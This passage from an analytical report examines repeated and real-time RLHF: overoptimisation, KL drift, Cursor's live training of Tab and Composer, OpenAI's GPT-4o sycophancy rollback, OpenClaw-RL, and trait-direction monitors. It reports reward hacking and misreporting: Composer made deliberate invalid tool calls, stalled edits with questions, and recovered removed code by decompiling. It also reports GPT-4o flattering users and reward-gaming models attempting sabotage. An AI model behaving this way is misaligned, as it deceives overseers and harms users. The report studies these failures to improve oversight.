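If the current model is three times as likely as the starting model to write the preferred answer and half as likely to write the other, the comparison gets a weight of 1.5. Refitting after every update would take too much computation, so the researchers refit after a set number of updates. Their method beat standard RLHF on a summarisation task and a chatbot task without any new labels. But it can only reweight answers that people have already judged. If the current model writes things that the starting model almost never wrote, few of the stored comparisons contain similar answers, and those few get very large weights.

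Collecting fresh comparisons is more thorough. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if a developer covers the same distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each:

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k).$$

In the example above, one round that reaches $d \approx 7.39$ yields no gain, while four rounds covering the same distance yield a gain of about 10.2. The formula implies that more rounds are always better, which would make real-time RLHF ideal, but Gao and colleagues expect it to break down beyond some number of rounds. The formula also assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay constant, so every round needs a reward model as good as the first. A developer who moved from weekly to five-hourly rounds would need about 34 such reward models a week.

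*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated repeated rounds of RLHF on a language model with 410 million parameters. A gold model replaced people and gave preferences on 1,000 instructions per round. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but hadn't disappeared after four, and for most methods the gains faded after three. The reward models did best when trained on comparisons from all rounds so far, which suggests that a developer doesn't need a full new set each time.

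The same experiment gave less encouraging results for updating a single model continuously. Restarting the language model from its original checkpoint each round was the most robust choice, while models that carried over weights from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. A system that learns in real time would normally carry its weights over, because restarting means redoing the earlier training.

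### Why the reference model must not move with every update

Developers usually discourage over-optimisation by charging the language model for moving away from a reference model. The training objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to it. In a single round of RLHF, the reference is the model as it was before the round began. With repeated updates, the developer has to choose between keeping the original reference and resetting it to the latest model at the start of each cycle.

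A one-dimensional example shows how much this choice matters. Let the model's behaviour be a single number that follows a Gaussian (bell curve) with variance 1. The KL divergence between two such curves whose means are $m$ apart is $m^2/2$, so a divergence of 0.001 corresponds to a shift of about 0.045. Suppose each cycle moves the mean by this amount in the same direction, and the developer resets the reference every time.

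| Cycles completed | Total shift of the mean | KL from the previous cycle | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.447 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 4.47 | 0.001 | 10 |

After 100 cycles, the divergence from the original is 10, although the individual steps add up to only 0.1. Half of the final model's outputs lie in a region that the original model reached about four times in a million. The divergence would average only 0.1 if each step went up or down at random, but training against a reward doesn't move at random. Gao and colleagues found that, in runs without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, as it does in the table.

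If every unit of shift raises the reward by $g$, the objective in this example for a shift of $m$ is $gm - \beta m^2/2$, which is highest at $m = g/\beta$. A model with a fixed reference moves to that point and stays there, whereas a model whose reference is reset every cycle moves a further $g/\beta$ each time, without limit. However, a fixed reference also resists changes users need. A developer could choose to move the reference only after a full safety evaluation, but then the model could learn no faster than the evaluators could test it.

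This problem didn't arise in the same form in the weekly rounds of 2022 and 2023. Bai and colleagues trained a new model each round and penalised divergence from the initial model, and Meta penalised divergence from the original model. By contrast, one variant that Wolf and colleagues tested penalised divergence from the model at the start of each round.

The practical benefit of a KL penalty is less clear than the mathematics suggests. Meta found that it made training more stable and reduced cases where poor answers scored highly. Bai and colleagues used such a small $\beta$ that they thought the penalty might be unnecessary. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like early stopping and didn't improve the true reward at any given KL divergence. They also warn that a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot while adding little KL divergence. Limiting KL divergence therefore doesn't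 guarantee that trait drift stays small.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) estimates how large a divergence a given amount of feedback can support. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and the best of $n$ random draws from a Gaussian grows only as $\sqrt{\log n}$. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula fitted the results with an $R^2$ of 97% to 99%.

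In the simplest version of the theory, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the upper limit on the gain by about 11% and adds about 2.3 to the matching KL budget. In the Gaussian example, going from 10 cycles to 100 raises the divergence a hundredfold. If each cycle brought the same number of comparisons, the model would soon move further than its feedback could support. The theory assumes a fixed starting model and pairs chosen without regard to their rewards, so fresh comparisons of the latest answers may support somewhat more movement.

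### Evaluation and release

Meta saved time on evaluation by first checking new versions with its reward models and using human raters only for major versions. The human evaluation used more than 4,000 prompts with three raters each. At three minutes a judgement, comparing one pair of models would take over 600 hours of rater time, more than the labelling in the five-hour example.

Skipping the human stage is risky because the reward model has already shaped the answers it is judging. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers' preferences for their trained models didn't match what the reward models had predicted. Meta's models also did better against ChatGPT when judged by Meta's own reward model than when judged by GPT-4. Meta used a safeguard that required little extra work: it generated answers for the next batch of comparisons with both the new and previous versions of its model, so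 the annotators' ordinary work also showed whether the new version was worse.

Reinforcement learning software gives developers little help at this stage. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 14 training frameworks and found that five have a mechanism for accepting or rejecting model versions. They list none with a mechanism for auditing risks such as unsafe behaviour. Companies may have such checks elsewhere, but a developer who automates the training loop with these tools still has to build one.

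### What faster training would not fix

Even if labelling, training and evaluation took no time, some feedback would still arrive late. A programmer might accept a coding assistant's database design within a minute, only for it to cause failures a month later. With an update every five hours, the model would have been updated 144 times by then. The early approval could have influenced all of those updates, and the complaint would concern a version that no longer exists. On a task with hundreds of steps, the developer would also have to work out which step caused the failure. Learning only from immediate reactions avoids the wait, but it rewards whatever pleases people at the time, as happened with GPT-4o's flattery in 2025.

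Disagreement between users doesn't go away with speed either. Suppose 60% of people prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one, and the reward model can't tell the groups apart. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the blunt answer gets a lead of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$. The model that maximises reward minus the KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

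If the reference model gave both answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, a 60 to 40 preference for the blunt answer makes the trained model about 58 times as likely to give that answer as the other, so it is blunt 98% of the time. More comparisons would measure the 60% more precisely but wouldn't correct this exaggeration.

Even one group of raters can want things that conflict. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other. Earlier in their project, too much optimisation for harmlessness produced models that told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, but a developer who does this still has to decide how to combine the two scores. A faster cycle would only apply that decision more often.

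Preferences also change over time. In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that standard methods treat preferences as fixed and align a model once. Their method trains on new preferences while reducing the weight of pairs that the model already ranks correctly. A pair that it ranks correctly with 90% confidence keeps only 1% of its usual weight in the loss. Combined with replay, this helps the model keep old preferences, but it doesn't settle which ones the developer should drop. In *Beyond Static Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that methods for continual alignment must reweight competing preferences and not treat everything from the past as equally reusable. The simulations by Wolf and colleagues avoided this issue because their gold model's preferences never changed, so old comparisons stayed correct.

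Feedback can also be dishonest. Suppose 40 of 10,000 comparisons concern a rare subject, and an attacker adds 60 false ones on that subject. The false comparisons make up about 0.6% of the dataset, too few to noticeably affect overall accuracy, but 60% of the evidence on the subject. Bai and colleagues could work with crowdworkers they knew. Early on, about 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the data, and the researchers banned a few who did very poor work. The developer of a public product doesn't know its users this well. A longer cycle gives staff more time to notice an attack before it affects the model.

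### Faster substitutes

AI raters remove most of the delay from labelling. If an AI rater takes two seconds per comparison, 100 copies can label 10,000 pairs in under four minutes. Li and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues (2024), in which training on AI preferences performed about as well as RLHF in summarisation and dialogue. But the gold models in the over-optimisation experiments were automated raters, so replacing people with AI raters doesn't prevent over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out another source of error, the difference between what labels reward and what people want. An AI rater can make that difference larger, and a fast cycle gives people less time to notice it.

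Programs that check outcomes are even faster where they exist, but a model can learn to exploit them. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues in real coding environments, where models that learned to game their reward later misbehaved more broadly and even attempted sabotage.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. It trains the language model $\pi_\theta$ on the comparisons themselves, with the loss

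$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The loss falls as the model becomes more likely than the reference to write the preferred answer $y_w$ and less likely to write the rejected one, $y_l$. At the start the two models are the same and the loss is 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the model becomes twice as likely as the reference to write the preferred answer and half as likely to write the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.626.

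DPO saves the time that RLHF spends fitting a reward model and sampling answers during optimisation. It still needs preference comparisons and a reference model, so a developer who resets the reference in every cycle faces the same accumulating divergence. Over-optimisation also occurs with DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula Gao and colleagues found for RLHF also describes DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judges quality.

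Asynchronous training reduces waiting within the optimisation step. In synchronous training, all the machines wait for the slowest answer in a batch. If seven tasks take two minutes and an eighth takes 20, eight machines working on one task each are busy only about 21% of the time. Asynchronous training lets the weights change while the slow task continues, but that task's result then comes from an outdated version of the model. PPO compares how likely the current and older versions are to produce an answer. With Meta's settings, it stops encouraging a good answer once the current model is more than 1.2 times as likely as the older one to write it. This limits the harm from old samples, but the model learns nothing from some of them. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between efficient execution and stable learning.

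Some evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning disturbs a model less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce fixed example answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's earlier abilities when the two methods performed similarly on new tasks. One explanation is that reinforcement learning uses on-policy data, meaning answers the model generated itself and was already fairly likely to give. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) reports that when fixed examples differ greatly from what a model would write, repeated updates can move probability away from earlier behaviour and cause forgetting.

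This advantage would matter for a model that updates often, but it has limits. The third version of Llama 2 learned only from answers sampled from the second version, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta reports that adding the best answers from all earlier versions largely solved the problem. A model that forgets little can still learn the wrong thing. If the reward favours flattery, on-policy training can teach flattery while leaving other abilities intact, so tests of those abilities would look normal.

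### Can developers repeat reinforcement learning?

Developers have repeatedly post-trained models with reinforcement learning. Anthropic did it weekly in 2022, Meta trained five versions of Llama 2, and Cursor now updates a model as often as every five hours. So Chan's claim in her slides on continual learning that "It cannot be done repeatedly!" is not literally true, but she also calls this training massive and expensive. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds with agents that built towers in a virtual world, and the first round alone began with 55,000 recorded episodes of that one task.

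The claim that RLHF is hard to run in real time is more plausible when each update repeats a frontier model's full post-training, with new human comparisons and a complete evaluation. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls repeated RLHF effective but "naturally expensive and time-consuming". Cost limits how often a developer can repeat the process, but AI raters and better hardware keep lowering that cost.

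The experiments with repeated RLHF also cover only a handful of rounds, and the most reliable ones restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They don't show what happens to a model's values after a thousand updates to the same weights. Restarting each time and learning from all the comparisons so far would avoid carrying damage forward in the weights, but the work grows with every round. If training a reward model on one round's comparisons takes one unit of compute, training it each round on all the comparisons to date takes 5,050 units over 100 rounds, while training only on the newest takes 100. A developer who wants frequent updates therefore has a strong reason to train only on the newest comparisons and continue from the latest weights, which lets drift accumulate.

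## Training on user behaviour: Cursor and GPT-4o

Much of the delay in RLHF comes from asking people to compare answers. A product can avoid this delay by using its users' ordinary behaviour as the reward. If a programmer keeps a suggested line of code, the suggestion scores well, and if she deletes it, it scores badly. This is implicit feedback, because the programmer is doing her own work rather than rating the model. It takes almost no extra effort to collect and usually arrives within minutes. But a model trained this way learns to get users to react well, and people can react well to an answer that harms them or someone else.

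### Cursor Tab: learning when to stay silent

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit as she types. She can accept each suggestion it shows by pressing the Tab key, or ignore it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company trains the model on these choices. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, whereas the 300 paid raters in the earlier example would produce 48,000 judgements.

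Too many wrong suggestions distract programmers, and a filter is one way to reduce them. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival to Cursor, used a small statistical model with 11 inputs to score its suggestions and hid any that scored below 15%. Cursor instead changed the weights of the language model, which a filter leaves alone, so that the model would stop producing bad suggestions.

In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

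$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1 - p) = p - 0.25.$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so the model gets the most reward by showing a suggestion only when $p$ exceeds that threshold. To set a different threshold $\tau$, the developer would give a reward of $1-\tau$ for acceptance and $-\tau$ for rejection. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

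Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method, which computes how to change the weights $\theta$ to raise the average reward $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(s, a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \,\big].$$

Here $s$ is the state of the programmer's code, $a$ is the model's action (making a particular suggestion or showing nothing), and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a$ in state $s$. Training adjusts the weights to make actions with positive rewards more likely and actions with negative rewards less likely.

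The average in this formula runs over actions by the current model, so the method needs on-policy data. If the old model showed a weak suggestion nine times in ten and the new model shows it one time in ten, data from the old model would contain nine times as many examples of that suggestion as data from the new model. It would also contain no reactions to suggestions that only the new model makes.

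Cursor therefore releases each new checkpoint to users and collects their reactions before it takes the next training step. This took 1.5 to 2 hours when Jackson and colleagues wrote their post. Most developers release a model after they finish training it, but releasing Tab is part of training it, so a safety test that took a day would delay the next step by a day.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01). If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would now accept about 30 of every 79 and see 49 unwanted suggestions instead of 70. The simplified reward for the same amount of work would roughly double, from 5 to 10.6, almost entirely because the model interrupted people less. This is a real improvement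 for code completion, and the reward measured it well because a programmer can usually tell at a glance whether the next line is the one she wanted.

### Composer: a new checkpoint every five hours

Composer is Cursor's model for larger jobs. A programmer asks it to fix a bug or add a feature, and it reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Developers normally train such models in simulated programming environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) argues that the main difficulty is simulating the user, because people direct the model and react to its work in ways that a simulation gets wrong. Training on real sessions avoids this problem.

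Each cycle starts with the deployed checkpoint. Software in the editor records how users respond to it, and Cursor's systems turn billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. Training then adjusts all of the model's weights. Cursor tests the new checkpoint and deploys it if it doesn't perform significantly worse than the previous one. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version that Cursor is updating. Even so, Jackson and colleagues call the objective noisy and say they need large batches to see progress.

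Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Edits by the new version stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't publish the underlying rates or the number of users, so outsiders can't tell how much of the smaller differences is due to chance. The first two measures also resemble the feedback the model trains on, so they suggest that the training worked as intended but are weak evidence about anything the feedback misses.

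The tests before each release include CursorBench, which Cursor builds from its own engineers' coding sessions. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), a typical task requires changing 181 lines of code and comes with a short, often vague description. Cursor also runs smaller tests of how the model works with people, such as how it handles ambiguous requests. Jackson and colleagues' post on the five-hour loop mentions no test of honesty, sycophancy or refusals. An update that made Composer more willing to agree with a bad plan could pass if Composer's code was as good as before.

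### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward without doing what the developer wanted. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in the live loop.

The first involved tool calls, the formatted commands Composer uses to read files or work in the terminal. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the chance of success is 20%. An honest attempt then has an expected reward of −0.6, while a discarded example has no effect on training. Training made honest attempts less likely because they mostly failed. Since the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, other actions became more likely, including invalid calls, even though these were never rewarded. Cursor fixed the problem by counting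 invalid calls as negative examples.

The second case was harder to recognise as cheating. Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes, and it can't lose points for code it hasn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Tab's reward for showing nothing works the same way, but Cursor wanted Tab to hold back when it was unsure. Composer's reward never made asking another question worse than making an edit, so the share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not intervened.

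A person who read one of these conversations would probably have seen nothing wrong, because good programmers ask about unclear requests. The problem was visible only in how often the model asked. Cursor caught the problem because it was already monitoring the edit rate, which this particular hack changed. It then changed the reward to stabilise the rate. The edit rate served as a rough behavioural version of a trait reading, since Cursor could compare it across checkpoints.

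Cursor's Composer 2 had also developed odd habits in simulated training, such as leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments or using no tool except the terminal. The engineers added rewards to discourage these habits as they found them.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step from data collection to reward calculation can contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and complain when it isn't, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is better by definition.

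This is right for some failures. A broken tool call leaves the task unfinished, and the user will notice. With many users, such a fault should show up within hours, probably sooner than in a test suite not designed to find it.

The contrast with simulation is weaker than it sounds, though, because Cursor also catches hacks when there are no users to complain. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes two hacks in synthetic tasks where the model had to restore features that Cursor had removed from a codebase. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's signature. In the other, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a programming interface. Cursor found both with AI agents that monitor training. Even in the live loop, Cursor credits its own monitoring for catching the excess questions.

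The argument also depends on users noticing the harm, and much bad code looks fine. Suppose Composer can write a database query in a quick way that leaves a security hole or in a careful way that needs more changes. Users keep the quick version 90% of the time and the careful version 85% of the time, because the careful one is harder to review. The reward then favours the insecure version. To reverse this, more than one in 18 of the users who would have kept the quick version would have to spot the hole and reject it. Most would not look for it, and an attacker might not exploit it for a year. In the meantime, the insecure edit would count as one that stayed in the codebase.

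Other harms don't bother the user. A programmer may be pleased when Composer praises a poor design and starts building it. Someone who wants help breaking into another company's server will be satisfied if the model provides it, and the victim can't give feedback. In these cases, more users and faster feedback make things worse because they supply more reward for the wrong behaviour. Requiring the reward to capture what users want doesn't help either, because it already does.

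Slower feedback may solve part of the problem. In early 2026, Composer usually received a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future models to work alone for hours before the user judges the finished work, making feedback rarer but clearer. A user who tests a whole feature may find faults that she would have missed in a single edit, though she could still miss a security hole.

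Cursor may have since stopped or changed the five-hour loop it was running in March 2026. Two later announcements describe other kinds of training, and neither mentions learning from live users. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. Its *Introducing Grok 4.6* lists data generated by an earlier model and reinforcement learning on a range of tasks. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026, and the editor was renamed Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

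### GPT-4o: when approval changed a trait

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users. The update was one of five major ones in the model's first year. OpenAI tested a fixed new version before replacing the old one, so this was not strictly an online update. But part of the reward came from users, and the tests did not catch the resulting flattery. A faster training loop would have to guard against the same problem.

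In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The answers became "overly supportive but disingenuous". A longer second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a risk to people's mental health.

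The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory of past chats and fresher data. One was an extra reward signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Unlike a kept edit, these ratings are explicit feedback, but they too come from ordinary users during a chat. In its first account, OpenAI presents thumbs data as a usual part of how it teaches its models, but in the second it says that this update introduced the data as an additional reward. OpenAI may have used the ratings in some other way before, but it doesn't explain the difference.

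OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have "tipped the scales" towards sycophancy. It believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thinks that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can do this in combination. A candid answer scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.2 on user approval. A flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the primary reward counts, the candid answer wins. Now give user approval 30% of the weight:

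$$0.7 \times 1.0 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.76, \qquad 0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.69.$$

The candid answer still wins. Suppose a second change, such as memory, makes flattery more personal and raises the flattering answer's approval score from 0.9 to 1.2. This change alone would not affect a model trained only on the primary reward. With both changes, the flattering answer scores 0.78 and wins. A developer who tested each change separately would have found no problem. OpenAI saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

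Before release, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, which cover subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who try out each new version by hand, felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related issues such as emotional reliance, but none of the tests it required before launch measured sycophancy.

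OpenAI trusted the favourable test results over the vague unease of a few experts, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test was poorly suited to settle the question because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and users' preferences between answers. A test that counts approval tends to favour a model that has learned to seek it, so the results that seemed to support the update partly reflected the model's approval-seeking.

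The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI edited the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before every chat, which reduced much of the harm without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

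In one respect this supports Cursor's argument, since real users did expose the problem in about two days. But they did so through complaints that people at OpenAI read and interpreted, while the ratings that fed the reward had been favourable. In two days, a model on a five-hour cycle would go through nine or ten more updates while staff worked out what had happened, each trained on users' reactions to an already flattering model. OpenAI could go back to one known version, but a developer running a continuous loop would have to identify the last good checkpoint among many, and would need to have kept it.

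The case is good evidence that a developer can change a trait by accident and not notice the change in ordinary tests. It is weaker evidence that thumbs-up ratings were the main cause, because OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without the ratings to see whether the flattery went away.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would block a launch over behaviour problems, such as deception or personality issues, even if the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. Until then, the tests that could stop a release had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also wrote that no launch is really small. If that is true of five major updates in a year, a developer that releases several a day needs a behaviour test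 fast enough to run on each one.

### OpenClaw-RL: a model that learns from its owner

Cursor and OpenAI pooled reactions from very large numbers of people. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can learn from a single person. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on a user's own computer and carries out tasks there. In OpenClaw-RL, the model behind the assistant runs on a server, which receives the conversations and updates the weights while the model continues to answer.

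The system learns from whatever follows each of the assistant's actions, such as the user's next message or the output of a command. A second model, the judge, reads the action and what came after it. It scores the action 1 if the user says thanks or moves on, −1 if the user asks for a correction, and 0 if the reaction is ambiguous. When the user's reply explains what was wrong, for instance that the assistant should have checked a file first, the judge writes a short hint based on that explanation.

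The hint provides a second and more detailed kind of training. The system adds it to the original prompt and computes how likely the same model would then be to choose each next token. It compares these probabilities with the ones the model gave without the hint. For each of the four tokens $v$ that the model thought most likely, the training signal is

$$A_v = w_v \cdot \mathrm{clip}\big(\log \pi_{\text{hint}}(v) - \log \pi(v),\; -1,\; 1\big),$$

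where $w_v$ is larger for tokens that were more likely to begin with. If the hint makes a token twice as likely, the difference in logarithms is 0.69 and training raises that token's probability. If the hint makes it 100 times as likely, the difference would be 4.6, but the formula caps it at 1, so that a strange hint can't dominate the update. After training, the model tends to answer as if it had already received the hint. Cursor used a similar method for Composer 2.5.

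Wang and colleagues tested this on school maths homework. They had one language model play three users of a 4-billion-parameter AI assistant, which updated after every 16 samples. A student wanted solutions that did not look AI-written, without bold type, numbered lists or boxed answers. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted warm comments with phrases such as "well done!" The users never mentioned these wishes in their first message of a session. The researchers counted how many sessions passed before the AI assistant's first reply satisfied the user three times in a row.

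They ran the test with one model shared by all three users and with a separate model for each user. For comparison, they tried two systems, Mem0 and Cognee, that save notes about the user without changing the model's weights. The table shows the average number of sessions needed across the three users, from five runs.

| Method | Shared by three users | Separate for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints together | 10.3 | 15.0 |
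| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Notes (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Notes (Cognee) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

With a shared model, changing the weights was clearly faster than keeping notes. With separate models the advantage disappeared, and for the student the weight updates took longer (19.2 sessions against 13.4 for Mem0). Wang and colleagues suggest that the three users' goals are linked, so that training for one helps with the others. They also point out that notes, unlike weight changes, take up room in every prompt. But notes are easier to inspect and undo, so if updating a personal model's weights doesn't make it learn faster, a developer has little reason to do so for simple preferences like these.

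The experiment also shows how quickly approval can shape a model's behaviour. Before training, the assistant's comment on one piece of homework was "Correct answer: 189 hours." Afterwards it wrote several sentences of praise with emojis, calling the pupil's work brilliant. The simulated teacher wanted this praise, and the answer was correct, so the change did little harm here. The student's wish was more troubling, because a model that satisfied it would help hide its own involvement from the teacher, whose displeasure would never reach the student's model. However, the prompt for the simulated student in the paper's appendix doesn't fit this description. It has the student ask for clear explanations and forbids requests to hide the AI's help, which leaves some doubt about what the student asked for in the experiment.

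The judge's instructions raise a similar problem because they count any request for a change as negative feedback. If the assistant refused to do something dangerous and the user told it to try again, a judge that followed the instructions literally would score the refusal at −1. Enough of these scores would teach the assistant to refuse less, much as with the imagined CodeBot in the Oxford post. Wang and colleagues report no safety tests, so it is unknown whether this happened. Their published procedure also sends the new weights to the server after each training step without testing them first.

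A separate model for each user solves some problems. It can suit that person's preference for blunt or gentle answers, and it limits the damage from malicious feedback, which Wang and colleagues name as a main obstacle to real-world use. False corrections to a shared model could affect everyone, while those to a personal model affect only its owner. The researchers also worry about privacy, because a model trained on one person's conversations may store private information in its weights and become a target for thieves.

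But separate models remove a protection that GPT-4o's users had. Many people complained about the flattery, and OpenAI fixed the model for everyone, including those who had enjoyed it. Someone who enjoys flattery from a personal model will train it to flatter more, and nobody else will see the result. The developer also can't easily run an A/B test on a product with one user. In a batch of 16 samples, the standard error of a share near one half is 12.5 percentage points, so the owner's reactions to one batch would reveal only a very large change, even if the owner judged well.

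The developer would therefore need a check that doesn't depend on the owner's reactions, such as running a fixed set of prompts on every personal model. With a million users, the developer would have a million models to check after their updates, and even a small rate of false alarms would leave staff investigating thousands of harmless models.

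## An experiment in monitoring trait directions during fine-tuning

A monitor can use the network's activations rather than users' reactions. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested such a monitor on four open models during fine-tuning. The monitor used readings on seven trait directions to predict whether each checkpoint had become broadly misaligned. On new training data, it missed 1.8% of the misaligned checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. It did much worse when the training method, the model or the model's starting state changed.

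### Finding the directions

The seven traits are honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, the researchers wrote five system prompts that call for it and five that call for its opposite, using a language model to draft candidates. For example, one harmlessness prompt instructs the model to refuse requests that could cause harm, and its opposite instructs the model to help regardless of harm. They paired every system prompt with the same 30 questions, such as whether it is ever okay to lie. This gave 150 activations (5 × 30) for each trait and 150 for its opposite. They took each activation at the last token of the input, before the model generated any of its answer.

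The trait direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1. For trait $i$,

$$v_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{+} - \bar{a}_i^{-}}{\lVert \bar{a}_i^{+} - \bar{a}_i^{-} \rVert},$$

where $\bar{a}_i^{+}$ is the average activation under the prompts that call for the trait and $\bar{a}_i^{-}$ the average under their opposites. Suppose these averages are (13, 9) and (10, 5). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8), as in the toy example of sycophancy at the start of the report. Because both sides use the same questions, whatever the questions themselves add to the activations largely cancels out.

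A direction found this way shows how the network's state changes when someone instructs it to have a trait. The change may be different when a model acquires the trait through training, and the monitor works only if the two changes are similar enough.

To choose a layer, the researchers tested each candidate by adding the direction to the activations while the model wrote, which should strengthen the trait, or subtracting it, which should weaken it. GPT-5-mini judged whether the trait had changed as expected, without knowing which text was which. The researchers chose layers where the effect was strong and at least 90% of answers stayed coherent: layer 14 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, 16 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 21 in Gemma 2 9B. Even so, the effect was sometimes faint. Mistral scored 0.521 on a scale where a tie counts as 0.5, so this test gives little reason to think that Mistral's directions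 control the traits they are named after.

### Seven drifts at each checkpoint

To measure a checkpoint, Nghiem and colleagues ran 115 fixed prompts through it. These included technical, ethical, emotional and casual questions, plus 15 that put pressure on the model, for example by demanding that it agree. None mentioned the traits. The researchers averaged the last-token activations over all the prompts and projected the average onto each direction. With $\bar{a}_t$ for the average at checkpoint $t$, the reading and the drift for trait $i$ are

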